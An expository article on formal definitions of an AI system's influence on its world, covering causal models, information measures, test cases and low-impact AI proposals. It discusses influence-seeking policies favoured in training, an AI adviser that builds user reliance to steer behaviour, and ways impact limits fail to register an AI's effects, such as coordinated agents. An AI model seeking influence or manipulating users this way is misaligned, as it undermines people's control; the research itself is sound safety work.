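# Formal definitions of influence for an agent or AI system within a larger world

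## What the question is and the models in which it is asked

Formal definitions of influence state mathematically what it means for one part of a modelled world to affect the rest, and how large the effect is. That part is called the agent, and everything else in the model is its environment. An agent can be a person, a company, an AI system or a thermostat. It need not have goals, though some definitions include them as an extra assumption. The definitions come from causal inference, information theory, robotics and AI safety, and they often give different answers for the same case.

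Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a town's water tank. In its first year, the tank never runs dry, the waterworks lets two engineers go, and a brewery moves to the town. How much of this is due to the AI system? The engineers might also have kept the tank full. The brewery wanted both reliable water and the tax break that came with the site. The system could have let the tank run dry on any night but didn't, and that ability seems relevant to how much influence it had, even though the year's records don't show it. Someone with complete records and a perfect simulator of the town would still have to decide what to compute to measure the system's influence.

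### Why alignment researchers want an answer

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend. When nobody can be sure that a system's goals are right, developers can at least try to limit its effect on the world, which requires a way to measure that effect. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows that the value of such a limit depends heavily on how long it holds. The paper models an AI adviser that can only talk to a person, and tracks the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. That fraction can grow, because some messages build reliance. If developers certify a bound on it only once, at deployment, they guarantee nothing beyond the trivial worst case. A cap enforced from outside throughout the relationship limits how much the person's guaranteed outcome can shrink, but does not restore what the adviser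 has already steered away. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. Oberman calls the growth rule a caricature, and the model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, so the exact numbers mean little outside it, though the point about how long a bound has to hold seems more robust.

Researchers also want to define "influence-seeking". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the phrase in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* for patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. Training an AI system amounts to searching through many possible policies, which are rules that determine an agent's action from what it has observed. Christiano worried that a policy that sought influence would do well in that search, because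 performing well is a way to get influence. The essay never defines "influence". One commenter complained that a Vox article had taken it to mean social influence over people, whereas Christiano meant anything that tends to increase its own power and numbers.

Christiano came closer to a definition six months later, writing as paulfchristiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous one, which captures "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Flexible means that the humans can decide later how to use the influence, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is easiest to satisfy with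 money, because an aligned AI can copy the unaligned AI's investments and pay the proceeds into a different account. But a group's share of influence can differ from its share of resources. If the AI spends everything on the far future and humans spend only a tenth, Christiano would not be surprised to see the AI turn its 1 per cent of resources into 10 per cent of the influence. He thinks the assumption is not really true but close enough to act on. The post does not offer a common scale for influence from a bank balance, a seat in parliament and a credible threat, which one would need to check whether two groups have "a similar amount".

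People's own influence is the other thing to measure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a conference paper on what they call gradual disempowerment, argue that AI could reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without any takeover. It would weaken explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and also the tacit alignment that institutions have because they need human participation to function. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, counts this among the most alarming risks of powerful AI and regards preventing AI harms as partly a mathematical problem. Methods for measuring the loss of influence are much less developed than the concern about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who stay numerous and prosperous, and may keep formal authority, while they lose effective influence. It rates that influence from 0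 to 1, but the rating depends on a "chosen assessment" that somebody still has to supply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for exploratory research towards a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who build causal models for AI safety, list among their key questions how to measure agency and how people lose it.

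### Dynamical systems and structural causal models

A definition of influence presupposes a model of the world. One common kind is the dynamical system. It consists of a state, which records how things stand at one moment, and an update rule that yields the next state. The rule may also take in noise, a fresh random input at each step. For the water tank, let L be the level in thousands of litres and let one step be an hour. Each hour the town draws D, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The AI system opens the valve (A = 1) when the level is 3 or lower, and an open valve lets in 2. So

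Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ + 2Aₜ − Dₜ, where Aₜ = 1 if Lₜ ≤ 3, and Aₜ = 0 otherwise.

If the level starts at 3, it moves among 3, 4 and 5 forever. The same system can be written as a table of transitions (from 3 to 4 or 5, from 4 to 3 or 4, from 5 to 4 or 5) that doesn't mention a valve. Finding the agent in such a table is a separate and hard problem.

A structural causal model replaces the single state with a set of variables. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which is independent of the other noise terms. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. In a model of a lamp, for example, the switch S is 1 (on) or 0 (off), the noise term U is 1 if the bulb works and 0 if it does not, and the light is Y = S × U, with one arrow from S to Y. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, so one equation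 can be replaced without changing the rest.

The first kind of model can be turned into the second by making a separate copy of each variable for each hour. The tank's variables become L₀, A₀, L₁, A₁, L₂, and so on, with the town's draws D₀, D₁, … as noise. Arrows run from L₀ to A₀, from both of these to L₁, from L₁ to A₁, and onward. In the tank, the level affects the valve and the valve affects the level, a loop that an acyclic graph cannot represent. Unrolling the model over time removes the loop, because this hour's level affects this hour's valve, which affects the next hour's level.

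*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) makes the connection in the opposite direction, by taking a structural causal model that contains decisions and repeating it each period. Its opening example is a saver who has a bank balance b₁ and income y₁ and consumes c₁. Savings are a₁ = b₁ + y₁ − c₁, and the next period's balance is b₂ = R × a₁, where R is the gross return. Savings are the only link between the periods, so consumption in the first period affects the second only through a₁.

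A Markov decision process is a dynamical system with one input left open. For each state and each action it gives the probabilities of the next state, and it adds a reward, a number that scores the step. In the tank one would delete the rule that ties A to L and might give a reward of 1 for every hour in which the tank is not empty. A policy fills the gap, and with the policy in place the process is an ordinary dynamical system again. Oberman's adviser lives in a process of this sort. Its state includes the fraction ε of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and the update is

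εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ),

where η is the strength with which the latest message builds reliance and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If each message closes a tenth of the remaining gap and nothing fades, a fraction of 10 per cent passes 50 per cent after six rounds.

Often the agent cannot see the state z and receives only an observation x, which makes the process partially observable. Levine writes the probability of a complete course of such a world as a product:

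p(z₁) × ∏ p(xₜ | zₜ) × ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ).

Here T is the transition rule, a is the action, h is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and π is its policy. The agent's behaviour enters only through the factors π. Swapping one policy for another changes only those factors, so two policies can be compared within the same world.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

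A simple example has three variables. Bad news about a company arrives (N = 1) with probability 1/2. An AI trading program sells the company's shares (A = 1) if there is bad news and holds them (A = 0) if there is not, but one time in ten it does the opposite. The share price falls (Y = 1) whenever there is bad news. Without bad news, the price still falls if the program sells while the market is thin, and the market is thin one day in five. The news is therefore a common cause of the sale and the price fall.

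An observer who does not intervene will find that the price falls on 92 per cent of the days when the program sells, because the news is bad on 90 per cent of those days and the market is thin on a fifth of the rest. The price falls on 10 per cent of the days when the program holds. The gap of 82 percentage points looks like enormous influence.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The notation do(A = 1) means replacing the equation for A with the value 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The sale then carries no information about the news, which is still bad half the time. The price falls with probability 60 per cent under do(A = 1) and 50 per cent under do(A = 0), so the sale raises the probability of a fall by ten percentage points. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but making it with a smoke machine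 need not. The distinction matters in practice for a learning agent that has to find out which of its observations respond to its own actions. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) splits the observations into those downstream of the actions and those that evolve on their own. It requires the do-operator for the test, since conditional probabilities would also pick out observations that are merely correlated with the actions.

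A counterfactual concerns a single case. Suppose the program sold yesterday and the price fell. Would the price have fallen if the program had held? We first use what happened to update our beliefs about the background. Given a sale and a fall, the probability that the news was bad is 0.90/0.92, or about 98 per cent. We then set A to 0, keep the updated background, and recompute. With no sale the price falls exactly when the news is bad, so on about 2 such days in 100 the price would not have fallen without the sale. If we then learn that there was no bad news yesterday, the market must have been thin, and the price would have held without the sale.

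Counterfactuals require a more detailed model than interventions do. Suppose an agent chooses an action A, either 0 or 1, without seeing a fair coin U. In one world the outcome is U. In another it is U when A = 0 and the opposite of U when A = 1. For either value of A, the outcome is heads half the time in both worlds, so no experiment that sets A and records the outcome can distinguish them. But the action never makes a difference in the first world and always does in the second. The equations and noise terms of a structural causal model capture this difference, while a table of outcome probabilities for each intervention is the same for both worlds. However, the equations have to be justified, and data on A and the outcome alone are not enough to justify them.

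### Entropy and mutual information

Several measures of influence are in bits. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, and the entropy of a variable is its average surprise:

H(X) = −∑ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has none, and one that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

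I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average entropy that Y still has once X is known. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y is a report of it over a bad line that reverses the result one time in ten. Without knowledge of the coin the report has 1 bit of entropy. With it, only the errors of the line remain uncertain, and they amount to 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits. A perfect line would give 1 bit, and a line that reverses half of all results would give 0.

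The quantity is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether the coin causes the report or the report causes the coin. It also doesn't separate the effect of one variable on another from the effect of a common cause on both. In the trading example, the sale and the fall share about 0.56 bits, more than the coin and its noisy copy, although the sale changes the probability of a fall by only ten percentage points.

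### Pairs that ordinary speech runs together

Actual influence is the difference an agent makes by behaving as it does, and potential influence is the difference it could make by choosing among the policies open to it. If the water tank had an overflow drain that carried off anything above 5, the AI system's actual influence over the year would be the same, since it never let the level go higher. Its potential influence would be smaller, because it could no longer flood the street. Accident investigators will mostly want to know about actual influence. Christiano's flexible influence is potential, because its holder has yet to decide how to use it. Oberman also uses potential influence, measuring the person's power against whatever the adviser might do, "exercised or not". This follows the republican idea that a person under a kindly master is still unfree.

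Influence also differs from control, the ability to bring about a chosen outcome. If a coin toss opened and shut the valve, the valve would greatly influence the water level, but nobody would control the level through it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that even long discussions of losing control to AI seldom establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and on this account people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Conversely, a valve that let in exactly what the town drew each hour would control the level completely by holding it constant, but the level would then have zero entropy and share no information with the valve or anything else.

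The last distinction is between influence on one variable and influence on the whole future. Opening the valve for an hour adds 2 to the next level, but its effect on the town's history is harder to quantify. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) takes the broad view with its notion of a causal footprint, the total of the downstream structural consequences that an agent's interventions make possible. Physically, an agent that acts through a port can affect only the region in the port's causal future. Within that region, as the paper stresses, small interventions can unlock large changes, which makes broad influence hard to measure. Opening a valve one minute late might alter the details of next year's weather, and a measure that counted every detail would rate that delay as being as influential as a declaration of war. A measure confined to one variable avoids this problem, but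 someone has to choose the variable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise acknowledges that, for human influence, deciding which forms matter and whose interests they represent is partly a normative judgement.

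## Criteria for a definition, and seven small worlds to test it on

Researchers who propose a measure of influence usually list the properties it should have, then test it on examples with two or three variables. There is little dispute about the right answer in examples this small, so a wrong answer counts against the measure. *On Information Transfer in Control Dynamical Systems* (2017), for instance, rejects an established measure because it fails on two kinds of example, one where nothing should pass between the variables and one where the influence is indirect. The lists of properties are provisional. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) state five postulates but do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy them.

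### Eight criteria

1. Correlation alone does not count as influence. In the trading example, most of the correlation between the sale and the price fall came from the news. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) argues that people often confuse the information one variable gives about another with the effect of one on the other, and assigns a separate measure to each. *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio* (2015) makes the recovery of a system's real causes and effects the touchstone for any measure of information flow.

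2. Zero influence means that removing the link changes nothing. People who read a zero will leave the link out of their model, or out of their safety case, and they need to be able to do that without error. Janzing and colleagues require this of any set of arrows in a causal graph. Conversely, a link that makes no difference should score zero, as Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, ask in the case of an agent that its observations do not affect.

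3. Effects that appear only jointly with another variable still count. Otherwise an AI system that worked entirely through such combinations would appear to do nothing. Janzing and colleagues reject measures that miss a case of this kind.

4. Backups do not erase influence. Suppose two AI systems run a power station and either could do it alone. Removing one at a time changes nothing, and someone who added up the two zeros would conclude that AI has no influence on the station. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) has a term for such cases, "coupled influence". It scores how far some agents reduce the actions open to another. A group has coupled influence when each member scores zero alone and the group as a whole scores more than zero.

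5. The definition distinguishes control from disturbance. The coin toss that worked the tank's valve was a case of disturbance. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a preference for reliable outcomes into their measure of power, by which a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses.

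6. The answer does not depend on an arbitrary baseline, time horizon or level of detail. If it did, whoever picked these could pick the answer. Abel and colleagues want their measure to work for any window of time. The level of detail is harder to deal with. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, starts from the variables into which people divide the universe, and different people could divide it differently.

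7. The definition applies to an agent made of the same stuff as the world. An AI system runs on chips that draw current and warm the room, and it may copy itself or build other systems to act for it. The forum post *agents detecting agents counterfactual versus influence* concedes that it is hard to define what an agent or a subagent is, and makes do with examples of agents.

8. Somebody can compute the answer, or at least estimate it. Regulators cannot enforce a limit that nobody can check. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on AI designs that change the world as little as possible, asks readers for tools that would turn its intuitions into something computable.

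### Seven worlds

In the table, A is the agent's action and Y is the variable it may influence, except in DISTURBANCE, where that variable is x. "Xor" gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

| World | Rule | What intuition says |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | A is a fair coin, and Y = A | A determines Y completely |
| MASKED | A and Z are independent fair coins, and Y = A xor Z | A makes a difference to Y every time |
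| EXCHANGE | Two bits, A and Y, swap values at every step | Each determines the other's next value |
| BACKUP | Y = 1 if A or B is 1, and both are 1 | A and B have influence, at least together |
| THERMOSTAT | D is a fair coin, the agent sees it and sets A = D, and Y = D xor A, so Y is always 0 | The agent holds Y where it is |
| DISTURBANCE | Each step doubles x modulo 1 (it keeps only the part after the decimal point), and the agent may shift the unseen, uniformly distributed start by one millionth | The agent changes a great deal and controls nothing |
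| PREDICTOR | Another system computes the agent's policy and sets Y, and then the agent acts | Intuitions differ |

COPY is the calibration case. A and Y have no common causes and no other variable interferes, so a definition under which A did not have full influence over Y would be hard to take seriously.

In MASKED, described earlier, the action reverses a hidden coin. A hall light with a switch at each end works the same way when somebody flips the far switch at random. The one-time pad, a cipher, uses the same rule, where A is a bit of the message, Z is a bit of the key and Y is what the sender transmits. The recipient can use the key to recover the whole message from Y, but an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message from Y.

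Suppose two coin tosses set the starting values in EXCHANGE. Setting A now would set Y at the next step. But Y returns to its old value every second step, so an observer can predict it perfectly from its own past, and A seems to add nothing to the prediction. Janzing and colleagues take the example from the information theorists Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani. The example also shows why adding up influence over time is risky. One bit of influence per step adds up to a hundred bits after a hundred steps, although the world has never contained more than two.

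Intuition is less firm about BACKUP. Suppose two pumps feed the town's water tank. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for the first pump will say that it makes no difference, because the second would keep the tank full. An investigator asking what kept the tank full all year will name both pumps. Both questions are reasonable, and we can't answer both with a single number.

THERMOSTAT is a stripped-down version of a common kind of machine. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes a control system as a device that uses energy to hold some property of its environment near a set value, whatever else pushes on it. A nail can also stop things from moving, but it draws on no energy and so doesn't qualify. Kennaway simulated a very simple controller for 1,000 seconds. Its output changed at a rate proportional to the error, and the controlled variable was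 the sum of that output and a smoothly varying random disturbance. The output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it was controlling. With the disturbance, which it did not affect at all, it had a correlation of −0.999. (In these simulations anything below about 0.05 was indistinguishable from zero.)

Methods that infer causes from observational data commonly assume that there is no causation without correlation. The usual defence is that causation without correlation would require two effects to cancel exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Kennaway replies that the cancellation in a control system isn't due to chance, because the system's function is to cancel the disturbance, and that the correlations stay near zero when the parameters change. In THERMOSTAT the cancellation is perfect, but if A were stuck at 0, Y would equal D and would be 1 half the time.

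In PREDICTOR, a rival firm copies the trading program, runs the copy on the morning's news and sells before the original does. If someone overrode the original program at the last moment, the rival would already have sold. If someone had rewritten the program before the rival copied it, the rival would have acted differently. So the action has no influence on Y, and the policy determines Y completely. Whether the agent influences Y therefore depends on whether we identify the agent with its action or with its policy.

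### Why "it changed something later" is too weak

If an agent has influence whenever something later would have been different without its act, then almost everything has influence. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example of a plant in a back garden. If it had been a different species, the particles around it would have moved differently, and within eight minutes atoms in the sun would have been in different positions too. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, regard this as the fundamental challenge for their project of designing an AI that accomplishes its task and otherwise leaves the world much as it was.

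Ignoring small differences doesn't solve the problem, because in a chaotic system small differences grow. In DISTURBANCE each step doubles the gap between the shifted and unshifted courses. After n steps the gap is 2ⁿ × 0.000001, which is 0.001 after 10 steps and 0.52 after 19. Positions wrap round from 1 to 0, so no two can be more than 0.5 apart, and a gap of 0.52 in one direction is 0.48 in the other, which is close to the maximum. One step later the gap has wrapped round and is only 0.05. A measure based on the size of the gap would therefore rate the agent as highly influential at step 19 and barely influential at step 20.

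A coarser description is not enough either. Suppose it matters only whether x ends in the upper half, which means a storm, or the lower half, which means calm. After 19 steps, the shift changes the weather in 95 per cent of cases. But the agent can't see the starting value, so it can't use the shift to choose the weather. The starting value is equally likely to be anywhere, and x stays evenly distributed after shifting and doubling, so the probability of a storm is exactly one half whatever the agent does.

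Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter during a nearly tied election. The voter ends up choosing Alice over Bob, partly because there were apricots and no biscuits, and Alice wins. They think this should not count as a high impact, since many minor things could have swung an election that close. They propose asking instead what changes someone could predict in advance from knowing that the AI was switched on.

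The result depends on the order of the steps in the calculation. As *The mathematics of reduced impact* explains, one can estimate the probability of each kind of world with and without the AI and then take the difference, or one can estimate the difference directly. Someone who suspects that the AI's activity will move a hurricane, but has no idea where, will find no difference with the first method and a large one with the second. In DISTURBANCE, the first method gives a difference of zero in the probability of a storm, and the second gives 95 per cent, the share of cases in which the weather changes.

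Readers of that post disagreed about how well this works. One commenter argued that when enough randomness goes into a chaotic system, the probabilities settle into an equilibrium that a few altered inputs won't disturb, which is what happens in DISTURBANCE. Another imagined an AI that answers a mathematical question with a single word, which makes the reader sneeze and so prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. If the AI can foresee this, the probabilities differ. I think both commenters are right about their own cases, which differ in what the AI knows.

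An agent in DISTURBANCE that knew the start to within a hundred-millionth could work out which half x would land in, with and without a push of one millionth, and then choose whether to push. It would get the half it wanted about 97 times in 100. This knowledge would let the agent control the world with a push that otherwise only disturbs it. But each further step of foresight requires halving the error in the measurement of the start, so twenty further steps require a measurement about a million times more precise, and the necessary precision soon becomes unattainable. *The Power of Intelligence* uses this exponential growth of uncertainty to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling even for a superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, adds that skill at many tasks consists of predicting the result of each available choice, which chaos can make impossible for any intelligence.

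Judging influence by predictable changes therefore solves the breakfast problem, but it makes the amount of influence depend on whose predictions one uses, so a better forecaster will find influence where a worse one finds none.

### Where the criteria conflict

Hardly anyone disputes that correlation is not enough or that a definition should be computable. The other criteria are more disputed, and some of them conflict in the seven worlds.

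MASKED and DISTURBANCE are more alike than they look. If the start x is written as a binary fraction, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first, so whether x is in the upper half after 19 steps depends only on the 20th digit of the start. If the shift is 2⁻²⁰ (1/1,048,576) instead of one millionth, it flips that digit every time. If the agent then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to shift, the outcome is that coin xor a hidden fair coin (the 20th digit), which is exactly the rule of MASKED. A definition based only on the action, the hidden coin and the outcome must therefore treat the two worlds alike. To count the hall light but not the butterfly, a definition needs a further criterion, such as whether anybody could observe the hidden coin.

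In BACKUP, the criterion for backups conflicts with the criterion for what zero means. If a link scores zero whenever removing it alone changes nothing, A and B both score zero, even though removing both changes Y. Janzing and colleagues explicitly allow a set of arrows to have some strength when each arrow alone has none. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* does the same for groups of agents. Scoring A and B together captures their joint influence but leaves open how much of it belongs to A.

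The demand for independence from a baseline is probably too strict, because a comparison needs something to compare with. In THERMOSTAT, Y differs from its actual value half the time if the baseline is an agent stuck at 0, and every time if it is an agent that always does the opposite of D. Neither baseline is the natural one in general. It seems more reasonable to demand only that the purpose of the measurement determine the baseline. For example, an operator who wants to know what happens if the controller loses power has a reason to choose the agent stuck at 0.

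Estimation is also hard in THERMOSTAT. A equals D in every record, so the records contain no data on Y when the two differ. Janzing and colleagues point out that observational data cannot reveal how a mechanism responds to combinations of causes that never occur, even when the causal graph is known. Someone would have to switch the controller off and observe Y, which few operators would allow on a power grid.

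Influence is even harder to estimate when the model doesn't specify which variables make up the agent. One can compute a given agent's influence from the equations, but finding the agent may require searching through the ways of dividing the variables into agent and environment. Ten variables can be divided in 1,022 ways, and forty in about a trillion.

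## Comparing the world with the agent to the world without it

On the simplest definition, an agent's influence is the difference between the future with the agent and the future in which nobody ever switched it on. In symbols,

influence = d( P(V | X), P(V | ¬X) ).

X is the event that switches the agent on, and ¬X is the event that it stays off. V is a list of variables describing the future, and d is a distance between two probability distributions over their values. The result measures the agent's actual influence, not its potential influence.

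Suppose the water tank stands at 3 when the AI system is due to start work. With the system on, the tank never runs dry. If the system is off and nobody touches the valve, the tank runs dry after three draws, which takes six hours on average, and it is almost certainly empty by the next day. In that case, the system's influence over the water supply is close to the maximum. But if the two engineers would have kept the tank full without the system, its influence is zero. The engineers still lose their jobs because of the system, but this counts as influence only if V includes employment at the waterworks.

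### Choosing the event, the variables and the distance

Armstrong and Levinstein base their proposal for low-impact AI on this comparison. They need to condition on the AI staying off, which is possible only if that event has a nonzero probability, so they imagine the switch-on signal passing through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. For simplicity, they use ordinary conditional probabilities instead of interventions. The gas makes this fairly harmless because nothing else in the world depends on whether it blocks the signal, so learning that the signal was blocked gives information only about the effects of the blocking. If the operators instead switched the AI on only in bad weather, the comparison would wrongly include the weather among the AI's effects.

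People may also react to the news that an AI is running. Armstrong and Levinstein would seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on, which leaves only the effects of its decisions. Later work mostly uses an agent that does nothing as the baseline, instead of one that was never switched on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that these baselines differ, because an idle agent can affect its environment just by being there.

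Another difficulty is that if the signal were blocked, the engineers would probably just try again, so the world "without" the AI would contain the same AI a few minutes later. The formula could then assign the AI very little influence. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI's calculation disregard later attempts. This makes the comparison somewhat less realistic, because it assumes that people build an expensive machine and abandon it after one failure.

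The choice of V matters even more. If V describes every particle, no world with the AI on is identical to any world with it off. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is then infinite for every AI, however modest. So Armstrong and Levinstein group together all worlds that agree on certain coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, so that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be on the list, but the whole county's can, if the AI's share disappears in the noise. Their penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination of values:

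R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|.

With many variables, this R can be tiny even when the effect is large. Suppose V consists of 20 independent fair coins and the agent fixes one of them at heads. The probability of each combination that is still possible rises from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹⁹, and the probability of the others falls to 0, so R is about one in a million. If the agent fixes ten coins, R is still only about 0.001. The total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event (such as "the seventh coin lands heads"), is 1/2 in the first case and 0.999 in the second. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other distances, and their picture of the AI confined to a box with many dimensions fits a separate limit on each variable better than it fits this maximum. The calculations below use total variation.

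### How much it helps to know that the agent is on

In 2015, Armstrong explored a way to avoid listing variables. He asked whether someone who wanted to predict the future would find it valuable to know that the AI was on. To set a scale for this value, he compared the AI with a hypothetical agent M, which maximises some quantity v and expands through space without restraint. Nobody would build M; the AI only has to work out what M would encounter. An expanding agent will sooner or later notice any other influential agent, or find that the other agent hampers its plans, unless the other agent hides so well that it has no effect. So an AI that M would find unimportant almost certainly is unimportant.

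Let Y be the event that switches M on, and let I(X | Y) be the importance of knowing X once Y is known. Armstrong wanted I(Y | X) to be far larger than I(X | Y), so that the AI matters much less than M. He also wanted I(X | Y) and I(X | ¬Y) to be about equal, so that the AI's importance doesn't depend on whether M exists. As a milder comparison, he suggested events that lead to the death of a single person, which would allow the AI to matter about as much as one human being.

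He thought it moderately unlikely that a universal measure of importance exists. The fallback is to take a class of utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible future, and to compute

|E(v | X) − E(v | ¬X)|

for each function v in the class. An AI that filters spam at a paperclip factory might raise the expected output from 1,000,000 clips to 1,000,100, while a paperclip-maximising M would turn whole planets into clips. The class has to leave out functions that care about X itself. If v rewards staples when the AI is on and paperclips when it is off, X is important whatever the AI does.

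Armstrong noticed a gap in the comparison with M. If the AI would matter a lot in M's world, for instance because it would try to destroy M, then requiring equal importance lets it matter just as much in the real world. The phrase "far larger" also has no exact meaning. Armstrong and Levinstein kept the utility functions and left M out. They take the largest difference over all the functions and over sets of other facts that one might know, which detects an AI that matters little on average but a lot in particular circumstances.

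The fallback is closely related to the original formula. If the class contains every function of V with values between 0 and 1, the largest difference in expected utility equals the total variation distance. A smaller class leaves out some differences. For example, if an AI tosses a fair coin and then either doubles the harvest or destroys it, the expected value of a v proportional to the harvest is the same as it would be without the AI. Choosing the utility functions therefore amounts to choosing both the variables and the distance.

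### Removal in the test worlds

In the table, removing the agent means setting A to 0, or leaving out the shift in DISTURBANCE. The middle column compares the outcome's distribution with and without the agent. The last column gives the share of individual cases in which the outcome would have been different.

| World | Distance between distributions | Share of cases that differ |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1/2 | 1/2 |
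| MASKED | 0 | 1/2 |
| THERMOSTAT | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| BACKUP, without A | 0 | 0 |
| BACKUP, without A and B | 1 | 1 |
| DISTURBANCE, storm or calm at step 19 | 0 | 0.95 |

The definition succeeds on THERMOSTAT, because removing the agent reveals an influence that no correlation between A and Y would show. In COPY, the result depends on what replaces the agent. If the agent is replaced with a fresh coin, the distance between the distributions falls from 1/2 to 0. In PREDICTOR, the result depends on whether the agent is removed before or after the rival copies the program.

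The last column registers the agent in MASKED, but it is a counterfactual quantity, so experiments on A and the outcome alone can't determine it. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) points out that a medical trial can't determine how many patients a treatment made worse off, for the same reason. The distributions of outcomes with and without the treatment only set limits on that number. In MASKED and DISTURBANCE, the outcome is an even chance with or without the agent, and these distributions allow the share of cases in which the outcome differs to be anything from 0 to 1. The lower limit on this share is always the total variation distance between the two distributions.

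The zero for DISTURBANCE also depends on which variables V includes. Suppose an instrument has logged the exact starting state before the agent's shift, and V includes the log. The log and the weather together then reveal the shift in 95 per cent of cases, and the distance rises from 0 to 0.95. A billion coarse readings can jointly determine the state of the atmosphere quite finely, even though no single coarse variable holds that much detail. The long list of variables that guards against a clever AI may therefore bring back the chaotic effects that coarse variables are meant to hide. Armstrong and Levinstein rely partly on the AI's ignorance here, since an AI that can't forecast a variable will assign its values similar probabilities in both worlds.

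Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse variables solve the problem, because chaos also affects coarse features such as the weather. A capable AI might also switch to a finer description of the world because the finer one predicts better, and its designers would then lose control over the level of detail. In a chaotic environment, almost any action makes the world very different from how it would have been without that action, so a strong penalty makes the agent do nothing and a weak one allows real damage. They recommend comparing probabilities that average over every disturbance the agent didn't cause, as the middle column does, though in 2021 they knew of no working implementation. A drawback of this averaging is that it gives MASKED a value of zero.

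Backups need a different reply. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and they suggest making each AI indifferent to the others. One way is to compute each AI's influence as if the others were off. This works in BACKUP because, with B off, removing A changes Y from 1 to 0, which gives A an influence of 1.

But the same assumption hides effects that need several agents, and Armstrong and Levinstein use this in an example where people want to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each compute one coordinate on the assumption that the other is off. Alice can report her coordinate and still count as low-impact, because the laser would miss without Bob's. In fact both are on, and the laser hits. Plain removal sensibly counts Alice's impact as large here, since the asteroid would have struck without her.

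A measure that handles both cases requires testing every combination of the other agents being on or off. With 20 agents, that makes 524,288 combinations for each agent, and the results must still be converted into shares. The method used for Alice and Bob also fails if the AIs can observe their surroundings, because each would have to reason as though the other were off while seeing that it is on.

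### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent causes while doing its task, uses the comparison to penalize the agent. At each step the agent receives its reward minus β × d(s, s′), where d measures the difference between the current state s and a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this baseline is a reference point for impact and doesn't indicate how well the agent should perform.

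Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a distance based on lost options:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) ∑ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

The sum runs over all states x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, shrinks by a fixed factor with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent cannot reach x. Suppose a room holds two vases that the agent can break but not mend, which makes four states. Ignoring the number of steps, the agent can reach all four states from the baseline, where both vases are intact. After breaking one vase it can reach two, so the distance from the baseline is 2/4. After breaking both it can reach only one, so the distance is 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases.

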